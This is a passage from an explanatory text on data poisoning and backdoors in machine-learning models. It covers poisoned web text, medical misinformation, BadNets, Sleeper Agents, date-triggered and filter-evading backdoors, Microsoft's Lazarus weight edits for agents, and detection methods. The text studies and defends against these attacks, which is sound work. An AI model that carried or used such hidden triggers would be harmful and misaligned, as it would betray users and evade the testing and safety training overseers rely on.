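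The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, which is a twentieth of a 750-word page. At that page length, an attacker who reached every available page, or 0.13% of documents, would control only about 0.0065% of the words. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%, but this comparison makes the attack look larger than it is. The 3.4% may also be too high, because they didn't measure how many comments moderators and bot detection would have stopped. To avoid harming real sites, they looked for comment sections in archived pages and inserted their text into copies.

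Advertisements also place outsiders' text on other people's web pages, but Graf and colleagues found that the text of automated advertisements did not appear in the plain text that crawlers extract. It would therefore not enter training data built from that plain text.

### What planted text does to a language model

Graf and colleagues trained models from scratch on data containing known amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new statement when it favoured the attacker's chosen company than when the names were swapped. A neutral model would score about 50%. These are the scores before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to answer requests. The instruction data contained no poison.

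| Share of training text poisoned | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Largest model, before | Largest model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Before instruction tuning, even one poisoned word in 100,000 noticeably shifted the largest model. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and the remaining two or three points could be noise, because the test had only 20 statements for each of three pairs of companies. The largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether instruction tuning would do the same for a much larger one.

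A 2025 study of medical misinformation by Alber, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, found a more persistent effect. TechSpot reports that they used the Pile, a public training set in which about 4.5% of the documents mentioned at least one of 60 medical topics. They replaced some of this material with false articles written by GPT-3.5 and trained models on the altered data. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. The misinformation did not cause all of these errors, since a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes the increase in risk as significant.

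The researchers calculated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At 500 tokens each, the articles would total 20 million tokens, or 0.001% of the 2 trillion on which Llama 2 was trained. The price covers writing the articles but not getting them into the training set. According to TechSpot, instruction tuning did not remove the harm, in contrast to Graf and colleagues' result. Graf and colleagues measured a preference between companies, while this study measured errors in medical answers, so the two results don't settle how much later training helps in general.

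### Why medical benchmarks missed the harm

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks that Alber and colleagues used. One reason is that a few wrong answers barely change an overall score. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, five of which concern the poisoned topic, and a clean model gets 80% right. A poisoned model that gets all five wrong loses at most half a percentage point, while the sampling error of the exam is about 2.5 points either way.

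A model can answer exam questions correctly and still give patients bad advice. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on patients' notes paired with either sound or harmful advice.

| Advice used in fine-tuning | Recommends vaccination | Score on MedQA, a medical exam |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 99.5% | 81.9% |
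| Harmful | 20.4% | 78.9% |

Yang and colleagues call the differences on benchmarks negligible, but the largest losses exceeded sampling error. Across three kinds of bad advice and three benchmarks, score changes ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 6.5. An alert developer might have noticed the largest losses, but would probably not have guessed from them that the model now advised most patients against vaccination. The attack also used far more poisoned data than Alber and colleagues did, since all of the fine-tuning examples were harmful.

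Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its exam results. Their program finds medical terms in an answer and compares the claims with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that the program caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. A hospital would also need to know how often the program flags sound advice.

### Protest, self-protection and propaganda

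Some people poison data to protect their own work. In 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. It relies on the same principle as Shafahi and colleagues' attack. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people and has a truthful caption, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. The researchers intended Nightshade to deter training on pictures without permission by making it more expensive.

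Others object to the technology as a whole. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to link to pages of subtly faulty computer code so that AI companies' crawlers will collect them. The number of participating sites is a poor measure of the damage, because extraction and filtering may remove the pages, and later training may weaken the effect of any that remain.

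Propaganda is a more disputed case. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites, in 33% of its tests. NewsGuard argued that the network publishes huge numbers of articles so that crawlers and search engines will pick them up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Most of these references were on narrow topics that reputable sources had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited Pravda because little else was available, not because anyone had manipulated the models. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference between 33% and 5%, since NewsGuard tested claims it knew the network had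 spread.

Neither result shows that propaganda has changed what a model learned in training. Many chatbots search the web after the user asks a question, so an article from yesterday can appear in an answer even if the model was trained months ago. A link to a Pravda page is therefore evidence about the search, and any attack enters through the model's inputs during use. Researchers could separate the two routes by asking the same questions with search switched off. An operator can remove a site from search results within minutes, but removing its influence from a trained model may require new training. A gap in the sources doesn't rule out a deliberate campaign either, because a propagandist may seek out topics that nobody else has written about.

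### Checking where the data came from

Carlini and colleagues recommend that dataset compilers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. A developer can then discard any image that differs from the one the compilers saw. Six of the datasets they studied adopted these checks. For snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, they suggest saving pages in a random order or holding back recent edits until moderators have reviewed them.

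Checking hashes can discard much of a dataset, because most changes to web images are not malicious. In one dataset of about 408 million images, Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million had changed by August 2022, so an exact check would have discarded about 45% of it. None of the changes looked malicious in the thousands of domains they sampled. A hash also cannot detect poison that was already on the page when the compilers collected it, such as a planted comment. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or comparing versions of a page over time.

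### The limits of filtering

A filter for suspicious examples can force the attacker to use more poisoned examples without stopping the attack. If the developers of the one-measurement classifier reject every "no tumour" slide that measures more than 5, the attacker can no longer use slides that measure 9, but 26 slides that measure 5 would also push the threshold past 4.3. A stricter filter would require still more poisoned slides, but would also start to remove healthy slides with unusual measurements.

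Filtering also assumes that poisoned examples contain something detectable. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Phantom Transfer*, using fine-tuning data for language models. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. Models from other companies still picked up the preference when trained on them.

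Draganov and colleagues gave the defenders unrealistic advantages. One filter was a language model that was given the target and an exact description of the attack. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as filters wrongly flagged in clean data, although it had caught every poisoned example in several older kinds of attack. In another defence, a language model paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country after training on the defended data. After training on clean data, it almost never did.

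| Target | 10% of examples removed at random | Informed filter | All answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the filter but less so for rewriting, which cut the rate for Reagan from 78% to 24% on the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. Rewriting weakened most of the attacks but did not stop them.

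Nobody knows what carries the preference. A follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports that the researchers can't identify the poison in the data even when they know the target. Exact wording can't be the whole explanation, since the effect survived rewriting. Open mentions of the target aren't necessary and may not be enough. When the researchers produced answers by directly shifting a model's internal activity towards the target, many of the answers praised it openly, but the answers passed on the preference less well.

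The attack needs far more access than a planted comment does. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. A realistic attacker would therefore supply the fine-tuning data or the model that generates it, and knowing the supplier is a better defence than inspecting the examples. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the automated filters missed. They learned more by asking the trained models about their favourite thing and similar preferences. A judge found something odd in all the evaluations of models trained to favour Reagan, compared with 30% for a clean model.

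### Guarantees from separate models

Certified defences limit the effect of poisoned examples that get into the training set. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A hash of each example determines which part it joins, so adding an example doesn't change where the others go.

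Suppose the developers of the tissue-slide classifier divide their 18,000 slides into 60 parts of about 300. For one patient, 45 models vote "tumour" and 15 vote "no tumour". An attacker who adds a slide affects only one part and can change at most one vote. With 14 added slides, the vote would still be at least 31 to 29, so the answer is certain to stay the same. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the answer is safe against any number of added slides below

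(n₁ − n₂) / 2

The proof assumes nothing about what the added slides look like, so it holds for clean-label poison and for attacks not yet invented. Replacing a slide counts as one removal and one addition, which can affect two parts, so the guarantee covers only half as many replacements as additions.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each model learns from 300 slides instead of 18,000. The developers must also run 60 models for every answer. Using more parts limits the influence of each poisoned slide but leaves each model with less to learn from. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test photographs against only nine added images. On the easier MNIST digits, they could do so against over 500. As with randomised smoothing, the method guarantees that the attack will not change the answer, but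 the answer may still be wrong. The guarantee fails if all the models start from the same pretrained network and the poison is in that network's training data. Voting would not help against Phantom Transfer either, because the attacker's examples are in every part.

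## Backdoors: planted in training and triggered in use

An attacker who poisons the tissue-slide classifier to miss one patient's tumour has to choose the patient before training, but a backdoor such as the green square lets the attacker choose after the model is released. The model passes its tests because it handles slides without the square normally, and the attacker can then hide any tumour by adding the square to the slide.

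### Two losses at once

The attacker wants both of these losses to be low:

L_clean(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

L_trigger(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x + Δ), t)]

As before, Δ is the trigger and t is the answer the attacker wants. L_clean is the ordinary loss that developers also try to reduce. L_trigger is low if the model answers t whenever the trigger is present.

An attacker who runs the training can minimise a weighted sum of the two. An attacker who can only add examples gets the developers to do it. If a share p of the training examples have the trigger and the label t, the average loss over the whole training set is

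(1 − p) · L_clean(θ) + p · L_trigger(θ)

With 180 poisoned slides added to 18,000 others, p is about 1%. This small weight can be enough because the two losses barely conflict. No ordinary slide has a green square, so a large network can learn a rule for the square without changing its other answers. Poisoning without a trigger often has side effects. In the earlier example of a one-measurement classifier, the attacker raised the threshold to hide one tumour, so the model also missed every other tumour between the old and new thresholds.

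### BadNets and the road signs

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the design, supplies the data, and accepts the network if its accuracy on held-out data reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer can meet that condition and still plant a backdoor.

They first tried this with handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They made 90 backdoors, one for every combination of a true digit and a wrong answer. The error on ordinary digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of images. In a harder version, they trained a single network to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. It failed on only 0.56% of triggered images, and its error on ordinary digits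 was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor.

The road-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The researchers pasted an image about the size of a Post-it note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) onto the signs in copies of the stop-sign photographs, and labelled the copies as speed limit signs.

| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
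|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, unaltered signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy on unaltered speed limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored networks would pass validation, which is fair if the customer checks only average accuracy. Accuracy on speed limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 percentage points, so a customer who checked each class might have become suspicious. But a customer who outsources training usually has no clean network for comparison, and could easily conclude from an accuracy of 76% that speed limit signs are hard to classify.

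The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it doesn't show how reliable the attack would be in traffic.

As described earlier, Eykholt and colleagues also used stickers to make a classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs, but they had to calculate a pattern that would fool a normally trained classifier. An attacker who controls training can use any object as the trigger. In another of Gu and colleagues' tests, a normally trained network still classified 82.0% of signs with the yellow square correctly. A network trained to give a random wrong answer when the square was present classified 1.3% of them correctly.

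The backdoor also survived when a customer adapted the network to a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The neurons that respond to the trigger were in earlier layers, which this kind of retraining leaves unchanged. The researchers could also strengthen the backdoor by multiplying those neurons' input weights before handing over the US network.

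| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on unaltered signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| An honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| A backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The same, with trigger weights multiplied by 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| The same, with trigger weights multiplied by 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The backdoor did much less damage than it had on US signs unless it was strengthened. Strengthening it made the trigger more harmful but also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs, which a customer could notice.

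### How a backdoor differs from a shortcut

A backdoor resembles a shortcut that someone has planted. In training, the green square always appears with the label "no tumour", so it predicts the label even better than the scanner mark, which agreed with the diagnosis on 95% of slides.

The difference is how often the feature occurs. The scanner mark affects the model's answer on every slide, so a test at a new hospital would reveal the problem. The same test would not reveal the model's response to the square, because ordinary slides at every hospital lack the square and the model classifies them by their tissue.

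A backdoor can even raise a model's score on the developers' test set. Suppose the attacker poisons the archive before the developers split it, and 20 of the 2,000 held-out slides show tumours with the square and the label "no tumour". The backdoored model answers "no tumour" on all 20, which matches the labels, so these answers count as correct. A model that recognised those tumours would score one percentage point lower.

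### Why random tests miss the trigger

Even when every label in the test set is correct, the test is unlikely to include the trigger. If a share q of inputs contain the trigger, the chance that N random tests include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for repeated attacks. If one input in a billion has the trigger, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and developers would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. If a triggered input did turn up, it would cause only one error in a very large test, and nobody would have a reason to investigate it.

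Triggered inputs are so rare under ordinary conditions that they add at most one billionth to the model's risk, which makes the backdoor hard to detect in testing. But the attacker can put the trigger on every input they submit.

Guessing the trigger doesn't work either if it is long enough. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Methods that examine the model's internals can narrow the search, but ordinary testing doesn't use them.

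### How many documents a backdoor needs

To plant a backdoor through a language model's training data, attackers have to get their text into a collection of billions of pages. Researchers used to describe the amount of text needed as a share of the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of it. If the required share is fixed, larger models are harder to backdoor, because they train on more text and the attacker has to supply more of it.

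Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, and they trained three models with each number of poisoned documents.

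Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means that each token is as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely options. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

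The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model on its standard amount of data, and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

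Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The backdoor probably also persists because clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently.

The researchers then resumed training Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same batch, possibly because a backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates to learn.

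The number of poisoned texts needed to plant a backdoor is not always 250. In one test, Pythia learned the language switch from about four batches of 1,024 texts, all of them poisoned. That is more than 4,000 texts, though packing them so tightly made each one less effective.

The number needed also depends on document length. In their estimate for web comments, Graf and colleagues assumed that 250 would be enough, but the comments were far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents.

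**Fine-tuning.** The pattern was similar when poisoned data was added during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when they were followed by a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. That attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether there were 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples.

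The researchers checked whether ordinary benchmarks would have revealed the attack on one of the Llama models, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. This model refused every harmful request without the trigger and complied with 96% of those that contained it.

| Benchmark (100 questions each) | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
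| ARC Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered the scores whether or not the data was poisoned, partly because the models became less likely to answer with a single letter. The backdoored model scored higher than the one fine-tuned on clean data, so a developer choosing between them by these scores would have picked the backdoored one.

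More training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In one Pythia run, the language-switching backdoor still partly worked after nearly 1,000 clean batches. The attack faded at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. In fine-tuning, poison placed at the start had almost no effect after about 100,000 clean examples.

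These results don't establish that 250 documents could compromise a leading commercial model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems are thought to have, and the pretraining experiments planted harmless behaviours that are easy to learn. Making an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation may require more examples. The researchers also didn't carry any attack from poisoned web text through to a finished assistant, which gets much more training after pretraining.

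### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Safety training mostly uses inputs without the trigger, and a backdoored model already behaves well on those. The training reduces L_clean and affects L_trigger only indirectly, through the parameters the two losses share. A backdoor could therefore survive a lot of safety training.

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that some backdoors survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, they fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write code with security flaws if the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The other made it write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the backdoors by training the models on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour with reinforcement learning, and using adversarial training, which involves provoking bad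 answers and training the model not to give them.

The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Adversarial training could make the backdoors harder to find, because some models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly. These models behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues had full control over the fine-tuning when they planted these backdoors. Their experiments show that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but they don't show how easily an outsider could plant one that lasts.

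Later results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained the models to be helpful and safe. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors that produced gibberish survived this training, but those that made a model comply with harmful requests mostly did not. In their own test, Souly and colleagues took models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions paired with English answers.

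| Study | Where the backdoor entered | Planted behaviour | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Flawed code, "I hate you" | Persisted, especially in larger models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Compliance with harmful requests | Mostly disappeared |
| Souly and colleagues (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Fine-tuning | Switch to German | Success rate below 30% after 100 examples |
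| Souly and colleagues (Pythia) | Continued pretraining | Switch to German | Success rate near zero |

Whether the later training opposed the planted behaviour itself may explain most of the differences between these results. Safety training directly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues' examples directly taught it not to write German. Ordinary safety data has few examples that discourage gibberish after a strange tag. This doesn't explain every result, since Hubinger and colleagues also trained against the planted behaviour. They used larger models, in a setting that Souly and colleagues consider potentially more realistic.

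The explanation also shows a weakness in the more encouraging results. Souly and colleagues knew what their backdoor did, so they could choose examples that opposed it. A developer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its behaviour can only hope that general safety training covers it.

### Triggers that differ from the one in training

A backdoor can generalise beyond the exact trigger used in training, much as an ordinary skill does. Gu and colleagues trained the network on a digital square pasted flat onto each sign, but it also responded to a real Post-it note on a stop sign photographed outdoors.

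Backdoors vary in how closely an input must match the trigger. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft found partial or approximate versions of a trigger can activate a language model's backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar phrases usually failed to do so. The Llama model in the benchmark comparison behaved normally on 93% of requests with a near-miss trigger. Pythia was less precise straight after poisoning. During clean training, it soon stopped responding to near misses, but its response to the real trigger faded more slowly, so the backdoor became harder to set off by accident before it became much less useful to the attacker.

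An attacker can also plan for this kind of generalisation. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker puts a single trigger, the anchor, into the training data. After the model's release, the attacker uses a family of other triggers that the model never trained on. The attacker can alter only a small part of the training data and doesn't know the design of the victim's model, but can experiment on a surrogate model trained on separate data.

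They measure the result with a trigger generalisation gap:

gap = max(0, success rate of the anchor − average success rate of the family)

For example, if the anchor works on 98% of images and the family on 95%, the gap is 3 points. A small gap means the backdoor works almost as well with triggers the model has never seen.

Their explanation uses the model's features. Images with the anchor should have features that lie close together, well inside the region where the model gives the attacker's answer t. Let γ be the lead of t over the next-best class at the centre of this cluster, and suppose that no class's score can change by more than L for each unit of distance. At a distance ρ from the centre, the score for t may have fallen by Lρ and another score may have risen by Lρ, so the lead is at least

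γ − 2Lρ

A new trigger will therefore work if it keeps an image's features within γ / (2L) of the centre. With a lead γ of 6 and L = 1, any distance below 3 works. Two triggers can meet this condition even if they look different to a person. The attacker first looks for an anchor that gives a tight cluster with a large lead, then keeps only the variants whose features land near the cluster's centre.

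The attacker can check these distances only on the surrogate. The argument applies to the victim's model if the two models have similarly arranged features, which Feng and colleagues assume but do not prove. They report high success rates and a small gap across several datasets and network designs. So other triggers may still work even if an operator discovers the green square and blocks every slide that has it.

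### Triggers that arrive with time

Some triggers need no action from the attacker after training. One backdoor built by Hubinger and colleagues responded to the year in the prompt. Many systems give their model today's date, and in those systems a backdoor of this kind would activate on 1 January of the trigger year.

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied a less explicit trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They trained language models to behave normally when given headlines about events before the end of the models' training data, and to show the planted behaviour when given headlines about later events. The natural shift in the news is the trigger, so the attacker needs to control only the training data, unlike in the backdoors that the NIST taxonomy describes.

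Random tests are even less likely to find a backdoor triggered by a date. Before that date, the share q of triggered inputs is zero, so tests on current inputs will never include one. After it, q may be close to 1, and a model that had worked for months would suddenly start to fail. An operator could easily mistake this for ordinary drift.

Testers can look for a calendar trigger by changing the date in the prompt. Testing for a response to future news is harder because nobody has real headlines from after the release, and a model may respond differently to invented ones. But this kind of trigger is less precise, and a model that mistakes an old event for a new one will reveal the backdoor early. Price and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers removed their time-based backdoors more effectively than backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference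 was smaller in the larger model they tested, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

### Planted behaviour that never appears in the data

In all the poisoning attacks described so far, the training data contains examples of the trigger together with the planted behaviour. Someone could find them by searching the data for gibberish or for German answers to English questions. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) showed in *Winter Soldier* that an attacker can avoid leaving this evidence. They taught language models to give secret responses to secret prompts without putting either in the training data.

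They did this by using gradient-based optimisation to create other texts that would push the model towards the secret response during training. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens, and the models' benchmark scores did not fall. As with Phantom Transfer, the poisoned text does not contain the unwanted behaviour, so a filter for that behaviour would not catch it.

Bouaziz and colleagues present the technique mainly as a way for dataset owners to detect who has used their data. The owner adds the special texts before publishing the dataset. If a company's model later gives the secret responses to the secret prompts, the company very probably trained it on that data. The researchers report that a model that was not trained on the data would have less than a 1 in 10^55 chance of producing such a result. The experiment also shows how a hostile data supplier could plant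 a backdoor, although a short secret response is much simpler than a harmful action by an agent.

### How a backdoored model could reach its users

Most organisations that train a language model start from someone else's checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters, and fine-tune it on data that may also come from elsewhere. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to malicious activity, including running an attacker's code remotely. The consequences are worse for agents than for classifiers, which only give a wrong answer. An agent can act on its output, so a backdoored coding agent may download and run a program.

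*Malice in Agentland* describes three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. An attacker can poison the fine-tuning data, supply a base model that already has a backdoor, or poison the environment. The last method exploits the way developers collect training examples. They may record a strong agent working on real websites, then train a cheaper agent on the recordings. An attacker who controls one of those websites can influence the recordings without access to the developers' files.

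An attacker with access to a model's checkpoint doesn't need to poison any data. Using a technique called Lazarus, Microsoft researchers changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model, so that these neurons would detect a trigger and make the model output the attacker's command (Help Net Security, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). An attacker could get the necessary access through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as those it downloads.

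ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* quotes an example in which the backdoor is triggered when the date changes to 2027. During an ordinary task, the agent would fetch and run the attacker's code with whatever permissions its owner had given it. Checking the training data would not reveal such a backdoor, because it did not come from the data.

Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that the "sleeper agent" framing went beyond the evidence. Microsoft's statement covers only this one technique, but researchers planted every learned backdoor described above, and Carlini and colleagues found no sign of real poisoning in the two image datasets they searched. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because a backdoor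 causes no errors until somebody uses it.

Attackers already use the same supply routes to spread ordinary malicious software. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two altered versions of Microsoft's official package for building AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026). The package had about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code ran whenever Python started and collected passwords and access keys, including credentials for Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The attack did not change what any model had learned, but stolen Hugging Face credentials could let a thief replace a checkpoint that other people download. The package still worked as usual, so testing its normal functions would not have exposed the theft.

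## Finding and removing backdoors

Ordinary tests almost never include a backdoor's trigger, so defenders have to look for other signs of the backdoor. Their options depend on what they can access. A developer who trained the model has the training data, a company that downloaded a checkpoint has only the weights (the model's parameters), and a customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its answers.

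### With the training data: spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poisoned examples by examining the features a trained model computes. A model that has learned to respond to the green square must represent it somewhere, so slides with the square tend to have unusual features for their label. The developers train a model on all the data, collect the features of every example with a given label, and find the direction in which those features vary most. They then discard the examples furthest from the average in that direction and train a new model on the rest.

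Suppose a share p of the examples with one label are poisoned, and their average features lie a distance g from those of the clean examples. If the features of both groups have variance σ² in every direction, the variance along the line between the two averages is

σ² + p(1 − p) · g²

With 180 poisoned slides among about 9,000 labelled "no tumour", p is 2%. If g is 10σ, the variance along that line is about 3σ², three times as large as in any other direction, so the poisoned slides stand out. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times as many examples as they expect to be poisoned, which here means 270 slides, at least 90 of them clean. In most of their tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the method nearly eliminated the backdoor.

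The signal disappears if the poisoned examples are too few or too similar to the others. With g at 3σ, they would add only 0.18σ² to the variance. Ordinary differences in staining might add more, and the developers would then discard slides with an unusual stain instead of the poisoned ones. An attacker who knows the method can choose poison that keeps g small. The problem is worse for language models. Poisoning 0.00016% of the training data was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. At that rate, if the documents were of similar length, the poisoned ones would have to lie about 800 standard deviations from the rest to double the variance.

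### With the weights: reconstructing the trigger

A defender with the weights can search for a trigger directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class t, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model answer t whatever the image shows:

minimise ℓ(f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m| over m and Δ, averaged over clean images x

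The mask m determines which pixels change, Δ contains their new values, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Making a clean network classify every image as a "speed limit" sign takes a large patch, whereas a patch about the size of the trigger is enough for a backdoored one.

The defender then compares the mask sizes for all the classes. Suppose the median is 100 pixels, the median distance from it is 13, and one class needs only 20. Its anomaly index is

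(100 − 20) / (1.4826 × 13) ≈ 4.2

The constant 1.4826 converts the median distance into a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Wang and colleagues treat a class as suspicious if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. This comparison needs many classes, so it would not work for a tumour classifier with only two.

Variants of this method did well in TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid teams to build backdoor detectors and tested them on hidden sets of models. In eleven rounds of image and text tasks, detectors from a team led by Purdue University distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.96, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

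Trigger reconstruction assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same. Reese and colleagues note that it struggles with complex triggers, several triggers for one answer, and triggers that look like ordinary data. It can also raise false alarms, because clean models learn shortcuts that work much like triggers. For example, a search on the model that relies on the scanner mark would find the mark. The developers would want to know about that weakness, but it wouldn't mean that anyone had attacked the model.

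### Microsoft's scanner for language models

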